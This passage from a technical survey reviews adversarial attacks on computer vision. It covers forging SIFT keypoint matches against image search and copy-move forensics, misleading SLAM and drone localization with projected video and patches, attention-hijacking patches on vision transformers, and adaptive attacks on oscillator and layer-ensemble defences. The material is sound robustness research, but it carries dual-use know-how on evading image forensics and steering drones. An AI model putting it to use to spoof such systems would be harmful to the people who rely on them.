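The same research group later did hide pictures. The attacks in *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* delete keypoints and forge new ones at the same time, and they succeeded against a search system with 100,000 images. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* describes using a small patch to change a keypoint's main direction. SIFT measures each descriptor relative to this direction, so the whole descriptor changes too. According to Doërr's lecture slides in *Content Fingerprinting and Security*, a change of 90 degrees does the most damage. These attacks are digital, and they prevent matches rather than make the system accept a false geometry.

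Copy-move detection in image forensics is a similar case. In a copy-move forgery, someone copies part of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture, perhaps to cover a person with a patch of sand. A detector can look for matching regions by comparing the picture's keypoints with one another. *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (Amerini, Barni and colleagues, 2013) attacks a detector that groups matched keypoints by position and, without using RANSAC, reports a forgery if at least four pairs link two groups.

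The attack first deleted keypoints, then added false ones, because a textured region with no keypoints looks suspicious. In a picture with a duplicated statue, deletion left two matching pairs, and adding keypoints raised this to only three. The detector missed this forgery and also missed a duplicated church window, for which no matches remained.

The false keypoints in this study were meant to look natural, so their positions didn't have to agree. In one example, 11 of the 12 matches between the altered picture and the original were wrong. If those 11 were scattered, RANSAC would discard them. Forging a consensus requires control over where each keypoint appears, and only one of the five injection methods offered that. On 1,338 pictures, that method's average injection rate was 17%, compared with 27.9% for the best method. Amerini and colleagues listed better control of position and scale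 as future work.

### Inserting a second picture

An attacker can paste in a small picture that already has many keypoints instead of forging them one by one. *Security-Oriented Picture-In-Picture Visual Modifications* did this against a search system that used SIFT and geometric checks, with 100,000 images, and reports that the method was effective. Doërr describes the aim as biasing the search towards an item the attacker wants returned. The inserted picture should cover a part of the original that was also rich in keypoints, and the attacker should blur it so that the system can't easily separate it from the rest.

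A geometric check gives little protection against an inserted picture, because the picture's matches really do fit one position, size and rotation. Suppose a pirated picture has 300 matches with its original. The attacker covers a region containing 80 of them with a small picture that produces 230 matches with another image in the collection. That image now ranks above the original, with 230 matches to 220, and both sets of matches would pass RANSAC.

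The small picture is really in the image and the system has located it correctly, so the geometry is not quite forged. The mistake is to treat the match as an answer about the whole image. A system that reported every large consensus set, rather than just the largest, would still find the original.

Many newer search systems first summarise a whole image in one descriptor instead of comparing its parts. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, altered an image so that a learned search system returned the results for a different query, such as a tower when the picture showed a flower. They also succeeded against partially unknown systems, though transfer to networks they had not seen was difficult. The attacker can choose the false match, but this does not show whether RANSAC can be fooled, because the attack matches whole-image descriptors and needs no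 agreement about geometry.

### Attacks on moving cameras

Visual odometry estimates a camera's motion from successive video frames. Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) also builds a map and locates the camera in it. Small errors add up as the camera moves, so SLAM systems detect loop closures, when the camera returns to a place already on the map, and use them to correct the accumulated error. A false loop closure joins two different places and can distort the whole map.

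*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) adds digital noise to the frames seen by a SLAM system whose keypoint detector is a neural network. In the unaltered frames, most keypoints lie on the outlines of objects. The noise weakens these keypoints and creates clusters of false ones on flat surfaces. Because the noise differs from frame to frame, the false keypoints do too, and matching becomes less effective. One version concentrates the noise in three regions that contain objects. The attack is untargeted and scatters the votes. Noise that changes independently in every frame is badly suited to forging a consensus, because a false motion would need false keypoints that move together.

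A projector can supply such movement. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues misled drones running the SLAM system ORB-SLAM3 by projecting video into the drones' surroundings, and they report severe localization errors. Points in a moving video can all shift in the same direction, as they would if the drone had moved. If enough of the drone's keypoints come from the projection, the false motion could have the most support.

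A static pattern can also make matches agree on the wrong camera motion if it is symmetric. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) places an object on a disc divided into identical wedges. If the disc has eight wedges and the camera moves 45 degrees around it, the disc looks the same as before. Each keypoint can match the one now in its old position, and all these matches are consistent with a camera that hasn't moved. Only the object and whatever lies outside the disc provide evidence that it has.

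The attackers optimised the segments to make one pose-estimation model predict similar camera orientations from different viewpoints. The discs then disrupted several other models, in digital tests and as physical objects. The optimisation targets the estimated orientation rather than the number of inliers, so it doesn't measure RANSAC's robustness. The geometry suggests that RANSAC would have trouble whenever the disc supplied most of the matches.

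Two physical attacks used less conspicuous patterns. *Adversary is on the Road* introduces patches that people are unlikely to notice, based on the finding that SLAM systems are very sensitive to changes in texture. The patches altered both localization and mapping in tests on vehicles, robots and four public datasets. The earlier attack, *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky et al., 2022), fixed patches in the scene. These badly distorted the estimated distance travelled, both in simulation and in the real world, according to *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023).

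Causing a large error in a distance estimate is different from making a system report a position the attacker chose. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* describes an attack designed to produce chosen outputs. It optimises several patches together with their positions in the camera image, and is meant to give an attacker full control of a drone. The attack targets a neural network whose gradients the attacker knows, so it isn't evidence that someone could steer a system that counts consistent matches.

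### Tests that involve RANSAC

Attacks on loop closure come closer to forging a consensus. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, includes a test on ORB-SLAM2, which normally uses RANSAC to fit a transformation to matched points before it accepts a loop closure. The attackers used patches and objects to make a T-junction and a stretch of straight road look alike, which produced 34 pairs of matched keypoints. When the vehicle reached the junction, ORB-SLAM2 accepted a false loop closure and moved the vehicle's estimated position to the straight road.

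This is the clearest example of an attacker choosing the false position, and the attacker did it by changing the scene rather than the image files. It covers only one pair of places, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The 34 matches also fall into three groups by relative angle, and we can't tell from the total how many of them supported the transformation that ORB-SLAM2 accepted.

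*Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor* (2024) attacks SuperPoint, a neural network that finds and describes keypoints, on HPatches, a standard set of image pairs for testing local features. The attack uses two synthetic patches, and the paper compares it to a copy-move forgery. Matches between two patches of the same design can agree on one transformation, which is what RANSAC looks for. But the attack was designed to fool SuperPoint, and RANSAC is a later stage of the evaluation. The paper leaves single-patch attacks and attacks on learned matchers such as LightGlue to future work.

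Flat patches may have an additional advantage against systems with uncalibrated cameras, which estimate a fundamental matrix. If planted matches all fit a homography $H$, every matrix of the form

$$F=[e']_\times H$$

fits them too, where $e'$ is the image of one camera's centre in the other camera's picture and $[e']_\times$ is the matrix that computes a cross product with it. The choice of $e'$ leaves two free numbers, and each further match fixes one of them. A false model can therefore fit every planted match and generally any two true matches as well. Two extra votes matter little among hundreds, but the freedom also lets RANSAC choose the pair of true matches that brings in the most others by chance.

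A direct test of RANSAC on real images would set an explicit limit on the attacker, such as one patch covering 2% of each image. It would measure how often RANSAC returned the attacker's model, returned the true model, or led the system to reject the image pair. It would also compare coordinated false matches with the same number of scattered ones. Such tests are hard to find. Chen and colleagues tested coordinated outliers, but on synthetic points. Attacks on complete SLAM systems are usually reported by the error in the final path, which could be large either because too few true matches survived or because the system accepted a false consensus.

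Research on attacks against place recognition also leaves open whether geometric consensus can be forged. A place-recognition system searches a map for the stored image most similar to what the camera sees, and may then check the match geometrically. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) studies attacks spread over the image or confined to patches, along with detectors for them. Its main experiments are digital and alter the features computed from the images rather than the scene. They test whether the search can return the wrong place, but not whether matched keypoints in that place would then pass RANSAC.

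### Look-alike places

False consensus also arises without an attacker. If a clock tower has four identical faces, a photograph of the north face and one of the east face can have hundreds of matches, and these fit a single camera motion very well because the two faces have the same shape. A program building a 3D model from these photographs may merge the two faces into one. Researchers sometimes call such look-alike surfaces doppelgangers.

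The photographs often contain evidence against the match, such as different trees and houses behind the tower. But keypoints on those trees and houses have no partners in the other picture, and RANSAC counts only matches, without penalizing a model for unmatched keypoints. So 300 consistent matches on the clock face can be enough for a model to be accepted, even if everything around the face is different.

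Robotics researchers call this problem perceptual aliasing. In *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018) describe it as one of the main causes of SLAM failures outside the laboratory and point out that it produces many mutually consistent outliers.

The problem persists in newer systems. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) examines an indoor robot sequence in which the window blinds had moved since the robot made its map. For a run of consecutive frames, none of the nine reference images the search returned came from the right place, even though the map contained a nearby image. A neural network that estimates poses from such references can then give a plausible pose in the wrong part of the map. The researchers selected this sequence because the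 search failed there, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. They address the failure by considering the robot's accumulated belief about its position when choosing references, since a robot that was just in one corridor is unlikely to be at the other end of the building.

*AEROS* (2021) divides older remedies into two groups. Some systems check each loop closure more carefully before adding it to the map, which requires tuning for each application. Others accept doubtful loop closures, then reduce the influence of measurements that disagree with the majority when computing the map. This works well against isolated errors, but a large group of consistent false loop closures can become the majority.

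Lajoie and colleagues therefore model the correlation between outliers, so their method accounts for measurements that are likely to be wrong together. It decides which measurements to reject while it estimates the robot's path. Suppose a robot passes two identical doorways and records 20 loop closures between them. One resemblance produced all 20, so together they may deserve little more weight than a single loop closure, whereas 20 independent ones would be very strong evidence that the robot had seen the same doorway twice. The same reasoning applies to 20 loop closures that all depend on one planted poster, provided the system can tell that they share a cause.

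## Whether other learned forms of agreement survive strong attacks

Some weaknesses of capsule networks may come from their squashing functions and routing rounds rather than from agreement itself. Three other learned forms of agreement help to separate these possible causes. Attention weights the parts of an image by how well they match one another, oscillator networks synchronize related features, and a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" takes a vote among the layers of a single network.

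### Attention as routing in reverse

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens, and many models add one more, the class token, which collects evidence for the final answer. In each layer, every token produces three further lists: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query $q_j$ of token $j$ with the key $k_i$ of every token $i$, and uses the results to weight the values $v_i$:

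$$A_{ji}=\frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_j\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad o_j=\sum_i A_{ji}\,v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. Each layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, with different learned matrices.

Hinton and colleagues described EM routing as a kind of attention in the opposite direction. In attention, the weights for each query sum to 1 over the keys, so the inputs compete for a place in the output, whereas in routing the wholes compete for each part.

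This matters a great deal to someone who controls a single part. Suppose that one key among 197 scores 8 higher than all the others. It then takes 94% of a query's attention, and nothing stops it from taking 94% of every other query's attention too. Under routing, a part has a total weight of 1 to give away. If there are ten wholes and the other 196 parts divide themselves equally, a part that gives everything to one false whole supplies about 5% of that whole's weight. (In the 2017 capsule design its vote could still be very long, so this isn't a limit on its influence.)

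### One patch that draws every token's attention

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Give Me Your Attention* that an attacker can exploit the missing limit. They explain that an attack's gradient can reach the output through the values or through the attention weights. In trained transformers, the part through the weights is typically about 20 times smaller, because the softmax is nearly flat once a few keys dominate. Ordinary attacks such as PGD therefore work mainly on the values, as if the weights were almost constant, and tend to miss this weakness.

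Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a loss computed before the softmax. If $i^*$ is the token under the patch and $n$ is the number of queries, the attacker raises

$$\frac1n\sum_{j} \frac{q_j\cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt d}$$

in all heads and layers together, along with the usual classification loss. A smooth version of the maximum combines the heads and layers, so that the attack can concentrate on those that give way most easily. Another version targets only the class token's query.

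One key can match many different queries because, in trained transformers, the queries tend to lie in one cluster and the keys in another, some distance away. Moving a single key towards the query cluster can make it the best match for most queries at once. In a controlled experiment with random tokens, Lovisotto and colleagues found that this took a smaller change per number when the tokens had more dimensions. A dot product adds up small changes, so adding 0.1 to every number in a $d$-dimensional key, against a query whose entries are all 1, raises the scaled score by $0.1\sqrt d$. In the coincidence argument for capsules, by contrast, extra dimensions were supposed to give protection.

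Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs by running 250 steps of PGD on a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner, which covered exactly one token. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the results when the attack used the loss aimed at the class token. DeiT models have the same basic design as ViT models but are trained differently.

| Model | Patch area (% of image) | No attack | PGD | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention loss |
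|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.5 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 0.5 | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, larger images | 0.17 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 0.5 | 69.4 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 0.5 | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 0.17 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

Adding momentum, not the attention loss, caused much of the damage. With momentum alone, every transformer in the table did worse than the convolutional network, ResNet-50. Placing the patch in the corner may have helped ResNet-50, since Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could hurt a convolutional network more.

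The clearest evidence that the attention weights themselves are at fault comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the features of a convolutional network into a transformer. On 100 photographs, one large version had an average precision of 54.4. A patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture reduced this to 31.8 when the attack used only the detector's output, and to 2.1 when the attack only drew attention to one of at least 625 tokens in the first transformer layer, without using the output. These scores excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch. A smaller version of DETR was less fragile; the same attention-only attack reduced its average precision from 53.0 to 29.5.

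Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Patch-Fool* that whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust depends on the threat model. Their attack picks the square that receives the most attention in the fifth layer and changes its pixels without limit. Its objective includes a term for drawing more attention to that square. If the gradient of this term conflicts with that of the classification loss, the attack removes the conflicting part. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with one of 196 squares attacked, the transformer DeiT-S was 16.3 points less accurate than ResNet-50. Under a faint PGD perturbation of the whole image, it was 18.7 points more accurate.

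Fu and colleagues suggest that global attention protects against faint local changes, and they found that PGD barely altered the attention maps. This may be partly because little of PGD's gradient passes through the attention weights. The perturbation was also tiny, limited to 0.003 (about three-quarters of one brightness level), and to 0.001 in the accuracy comparison.

Patch-Fool defines its attention reward after the softmax, where the gradient is small. Lovisotto and colleagues tried that reward with their own optimiser and a fixed patch position, which left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B with 52.9%. A momentum attack with no attention term left them with 3.1% and 16.8%, so an attack designed for a particular architecture can be weaker than a plain one. A gradient-free random search was weaker still, leaving 49.8% and 57.3%, so the failure of such a search is weak evidence of robustness.

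Lovisotto and colleagues report that in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021), an ordinary patch attack drew the model's attention to the patch without a special loss. They also report that the patch worked at other positions in the image.

Some later defences try to fix the attention mechanism, as *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) does for networks that label every pixel. Others adapt certified patch defences to transformers. Ordinary attention can't certify robustness to patches because it puts no useful limit on one token's influence.

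### Oscillators that pull each other into line

In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) replaced ordinary units with oscillators, an idea from physics and neuroscience. The Kuramoto model describes how coupled oscillators, such as fireflies that flash near one another, come to move in step. In the network, known as AKOrN, each oscillator is an arrow $x_i$ of length 1 in $N$ dimensions. Its direction changes over several rounds:

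$$\Delta x_i=\Omega_i x_i+\text{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i+\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big),\qquad x_i\leftarrow\frac{x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\|x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i\|}.$$

The matrix $\Omega_i$ makes the arrow rotate by itself. The vector $c_i$, which comes from the image or the layer below, pulls the arrow towards the direction of $c_i$. The learned matrices $J_{ij}$ determine how the other oscillators pull on the arrow, either into alignment with them or away from it. $\text{Proj}_{x_i}(y)=y-(y\cdot x_i)\,x_i$ keeps only the part of the pull perpendicular to the arrow, and $\gamma$ sets the step size.

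Features of one object can thus point the same way, while features of another object point elsewhere. The next layer uses the lengths of weighted sums of these arrows, which are long when the weighted arrows line up. Agreement therefore determines what gets through to that layer, much as it does when a capsule network adds up its votes.

This might resist an attack on a few features because an oscillator's neighbours can outweigh a change to its own input. Suppose four neighbours all point right and each pulls with a strength of 1, and an attacker makes the oscillator's input $c_i$ pull upwards with a strength of 1. The combined pull is (4, 1), so the oscillator settles only 14 degrees away from its neighbours. But if a perturbation of the whole image turns the inputs of all five oscillators, the neighbours no longer keep it near its original direction.

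The claimed robustness is still striking because Miyato and colleagues trained the network only on clean images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, limiting changes to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The gradient can vary between runs because the oscillators can start in random directions, so the team combined AutoAttack with expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over several random draws. The table shows their results in per cent, plus one later result in the last row.

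| Network | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet trained on noisy images | 83.9 | 25.5 |
| Oscillators, convolutional | 88.9 | 58.9 |
| Oscillators, convolution and attention | 91.2 | 51.6 |
| Oscillators, $N=2$ | 84.6 | 64.9 |
| Same, without the projection | 89.9 | 0.1 |
| Oscillators, $N=4$ (later test) | 91.9 | 0.05 |

The last two rows make it hard to attribute the robustness to agreement. Removing the projection eliminates almost all the robustness, even though the oscillators still pull each other toward alignment. Miyato and colleagues note that the oscillators also stay on the sphere without the projection, because each update rescales them.

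The dimension $N$ raises a similar problem. In a test of grouping image features into objects, on synthetic scenes with textured backgrounds, the network scored 80.5 out of 100 with $N=4$ and only 44.6 with $N=2$. So the setting that binds parts well gives almost no robustness, and the setting that resists attack binds them poorly. (The tests used different images and tasks, so this isn't a direct trade-off within one network.)

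The projection may matter for a less attractive reason. Suppose that the total pull on an oscillator has a fixed direction and a length $L$, and ignore the oscillator's own rotation. If its angle from the pull is $\varphi$, one update changes the angle to

$$\varphi-\arctan(\gamma L\sin\varphi)\approx\varphi\,(1-\gamma L)\quad\text{for small }\varphi .$$

The oscillator settles only if $\gamma L$ is below 2. With $\gamma L=10$, an oscillator that starts 10 degrees from the target overshoots it by 50 degrees. Without the projection, the same pull would leave it within 1 degree of the target. Miyato and colleagues observed noisy oscillators at $N=2$, but they don't say that overshooting caused the noise. Noise inside the network could make training more demanding and the network more robust, or it could only make the network appear robust by sending the attacker's gradient in the wrong direction.

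### Follow-up tests of the oscillator network

Two other studies give reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) explains that an earlier oscillation-inspired design resists attack because its gradients are so steep that they become unstable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks, so smooth oscillator updates don't rule out masking.

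In the main follow-up, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) first trained an oscillator network without labels, to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then trained it to classify. They tested this network and the ordinary oscillator network with the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. Their network had a robust accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary one. The $N=4$ result in the table also comes from this paper, and none of their other $N=4$ networks scored above 4.0%.

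Habibi and colleagues tested for gradient masking in several ways. Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered their network's accuracy from 79.8% to 76.1%. Accuracy was 81.8% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Both results are consistent with informative gradients. But adversarial images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered accuracy to 70.6%, so an attacker who never saw the network did more damage than one with full access to it. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further.

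The original design didn't show this warning sign, since the transferred images left it at 67.0% and the direct attack left it at 65.0%. But Habibi and colleagues were developing the method rather than trying to break it, and they used largely standard attacks. There has been a follow-up measurement of the claim, but apparently no independent adaptive attack.

### A vote among the layers of one network

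*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) has been tested with a strong attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack changes a network's final answer from "dog" to "car", the features in earlier layers often still look like a dog. They therefore trained a separate simple classifier on each of many layers and let these classifiers vote.

The network also receives each image at four resolutions. For CIFAR-10, the defence shrinks the 32 by 32 pixel image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges the small versions again, and stacks them with the full-size one. It adds random noise, shifts each version by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. An attack then has to work on all four versions despite the random changes.

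An ordinary average of the layers' scores would let one badly fooled layer decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their alternative, CrossMax, from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that one extreme bid can't set the price. It starts from a table with a row for each layer and a column for each class:

1. In each row, subtract the highest score, so that every layer's favourite class gets 0.
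2. In each column, subtract the highest remaining score, so that every class has 0 as its best.
3. For each class, take the third-highest value in its column, or the median in some versions.
4. Choose the class for which this value is highest.

Suppose five layers score "dog" and "car" as follows, and an attacker has taken over the fifth.

| Layer | Dog | Car | Dog after steps 1 and 2 | Car after steps 1 and 2 |
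|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The average is higher for "car" (5.2) than for "dog" (3.2). CrossMax compares the third-highest values, 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", and correctly picks "dog".

CrossMax can also give a high score to a class that no layer ranks first. If all five layers scored "car" exactly 2 below "dog", the second step would raise "car" to 0 in every layer and produce a tie. The final value depends on how evenly the layers score a class as well as how highly they score it. An attacker might be able to make the scores even deliberately.

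Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, under AutoAttack with a limit of 8 brightness levels. They used no adversarial training, and adding a little raised the figures to about 78% and 51%. They also found that attacks on the network tended to produce visible features of the target class, and took this as further support for its robustness.

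### The adaptive attack and the reply

CrossMax gives an attacker a poor gradient for much the same reason that it resists a single fooled layer. Only a few layers determine each class's score at a time, and when an attacker changes the output of one, a different layer can start to determine the score instead. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented this switching as an advantage of the design.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack was reliable. Their plots of the loss had sharp spikes, which became much less severe when they fixed or averaged out the randomness. They then changed the network's final layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial version nearby. The original attack found such a version for only 60% of the images.

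They trained the defence with its developers' own code and attacked it in stages. The main change was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, compute the adversarial images on that simplified network, and test the complete network on them. They then averaged the gradient over many random draws, took more steps and used a different loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent for 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

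| Attack, each stage adding to the last | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Images computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result from this and a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

(AutoAttack is a separate attack, so the stages begin with PGD.)

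Testing on 100 images gives a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, far too small to explain the 51-point fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The developers hadn't released their best models, so the test used one with 62% robust accuracy under AutoAttack instead of the 72% originally claimed. A larger model might therefore keep more of its accuracy.

These figures correct an earlier version of the evaluation by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, which reported robust accuracy close to zero because of a programming error. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its limit of 8 brightness levels from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the total change could therefore reach 160 levels. Zhang and colleagues accepted the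 correction.

Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers available for voting, and kept the changes within 8 levels. He reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than the corrected evaluation's 13.6% but less than half the original 48%, so his own test supports the conclusion that AutoAttack had overstated the robustness.

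His other objection resembles the claim that capsule networks can "deflect" attacks. He showed a lecture audience two successful adversarial images and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the network had. If that were typical, many of the successful attacks wouldn't count against the defence. But two selected pictures can't show how common it is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations had an interpretable form.

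### Attacks that go around the weighting step

The attack on CrossMax closely resembles Gu, Wu and Tresp's vote attack on capsule networks. Both attacks replace the weighting step (routing, in capsule networks) with a plain average when computing the gradient. The attention loss has a similar purpose, because it acts on the scores before the softmax flattens them. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent before and after this one change to the attack.

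| System | What the attacker may change | Through the weighting step | Around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network, CIFAR-10 | Every pixel slightly | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| CrossMax, CIFAR-10 | Every pixel slightly | 54.0 | 32.6 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | One square | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | One square | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| Oscillators, CIFAR-10 | Every pixel slightly | 65.0 | Not reported |

The systems fail for different reasons, however. A patch on a transformer's input initially changes only one of 197 tokens, but attention lets that token influence all the others. CrossMax limits the influence of any single layer, but all the layers depend on the same pixels, so one perturbation can affect all of them.

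The oscillator networks' results differ most from those of the capsule network. Adversarial images computed on convolutional networks fooled the capsule network more than 80% of the time, but the oscillator networks correctly classified 67% to 71% of images computed on ResNet-50. Some of the oscillator networks' robustness may therefore be real, even if binding isn't the cause.

An attacker could test this the same way as with capsules and CrossMax. Oscillators trained without the projection had almost no robustness, so the attacker could remove the projection from a trained network to compute the gradient, then test the resulting images on the intact network. If removing the projection changed the network's answers too much for the images to transfer, the attacker could instead keep it and shrink the step size $\gamma$ during the attack to stop the oscillators from overshooting.

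## Whether teaching a network its parts makes it harder to fool

A capsule network learns its parts without labels, so they may not correspond to anything as definite as a wing. Other researchers have trained networks to find parts that people have named and outlined, hoping that each part would act as a separate check. To get a bird classified as a car, an attacker would then have to make the network detect wheels where the legs are and a windscreen where the head is, all in positions that suit a car.

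The checks on different parts are separate only if a single perturbation can't fool them all, but the network computes every part's label from the same pixels. These labels often include the class, as in "bird head" and "dog head". An attacker can then change the animal named in each label without changing the parts' shapes or positions. A check on arrangement would accept the false answer, because birds and dogs both have a head joined to a torso.

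### Classifying from a map of parts

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, joined two networks. A segmenter built on the convolutional network ResNet-50 labels every pixel as a particular part or as background, and a tiny classifier then identifies the object from this map alone. One version of the model shrinks each part's map to a 4 by 4 grid. Another describes each part by five numbers: a confidence score, two coordinates for its centre, and its spread in height and width.

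They trained both networks together on adversarial images, with one loss for the class and another for the part labels. For comparison, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 of nearly the same size (25.6 million parameters, against 26.7 million). They used three datasets:

- Part-ImageNet has 24,095 photographs in 11 broad classes, such as quadrupeds and reptiles, with two to five parts per object.
- Cityscapes provided 29,728 people and vehicles cut out of street scenes.
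- PASCAL-Part provided 3,662 pictures of aeroplanes, birds, cars, cats and dogs.

The table gives percentage accuracy, first without an attack and then under AutoAttack with a limit of 8 brightness levels. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between ordinary and robust accuracy.

| Training | Network | Part-ImageNet | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
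| PGD | ResNet-50 | 74.7 / 37.7 | 79.5 / 68.4 | 47.1 / 37.8 |
| PGD | Part model, 4 by 4 grid | 85.6 / 39.4 | 94.8 / 70.2 | 49.6 / 38.5 |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6 / 7.7 | 96.7 / 52.5 | 80.2 / 12.6 |
| TRADES | Part model, 4 by 4 grid | 90.9 / 19.8 | 97.1 / 62.5 | 83.1 / 29.9 |

After PGD training, the part model leads ResNet-50 by less than two points in robust accuracy. The leads of 10 to 17 points come from TRADES models tuned for high ordinary accuracy, which left ResNet-50 with little robustness on two of the datasets. At an intermediate setting, both networks had an ordinary accuracy of 83.4% on Part-ImageNet, while robust accuracy was 38.0% for the part model and 31.2% for ResNet-50.

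Parts gave no protection at this limit without adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced both versions of the part model to 0.0% on Part-ImageNet.

These attacks targeted the part detector and the classifier together, because gradients pass through both. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the segmenter. One put nine-tenths of its weight on corrupting the part labels, and it was weaker than plain PGD, leaving the grid version with 57.5% accuracy on Part-ImageNet compared with 45.4%. Another first pushed the segmentation map towards that of an object from a wrong class and then attacked the classification. It left 44.0%, but AutoAttack was stronger and left 39.4%. Accuracy fell to 1.1% when they raised the perturbation limit to 32 levels, so there is little sign of gradient masking.

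In the successful attacks examined, most of the object's pixels received part labels from a wrong class, but the outlines and arrangement of the parts and the object's boundary with the background stayed correct.

### Labels or arrangement

Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same part model without part labels to separate the effect of the labels from that of the architecture. On Part-ImageNet, ordinary accuracy was 76.9% without labels and 85.6% with them, but robust accuracy was about the same (39.6% without and 39.4% with). The small gain in robust accuracy over ResNet-50 therefore doesn't depend on named parts. Labels may still help indirectly, since training can trade some ordinary accuracy for robustness, but this comparison covered only PGD training.

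Giving the classifier the positions of the parts made no difference to robustness. When the researchers shrank each part's map to a single number, the classifier received the amount of each part but not its location. Robust accuracy was 39.9%, the same as for a model that used a 4 by 4 grid and was trained with the same settings. The segmenter may already use the arrangement of the parts when it labels each pixel, because it takes in a large area around that pixel, so the test only rules out a benefit from also giving the classifier the positions.

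Training on outlines of whole objects instead of parts worked almost as well, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a robust accuracy of 39.2%.

### Rules about which parts touch

A stricter check on arrangement is the central feature of ROCK, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, based on a psychological theory of how people recognise objects. ROCK also begins by labelling parts, on a grid of 28 by 28 cells. For each class, it keeps the largest connected region of each part and checks which regions touch. People wrote the rules in advance, such as that a bird's head should touch its torso. The score of class $c$ is

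$$S_c=\frac{\sum_r N_r\,m_r\,P_r}{\sum_r N_r},$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if the image satisfies rule $r$ and 0 if it doesn't, $P_r$ is the total confidence of the cells in the two parts, and $N_r$ is how often the two parts touch in the training images.

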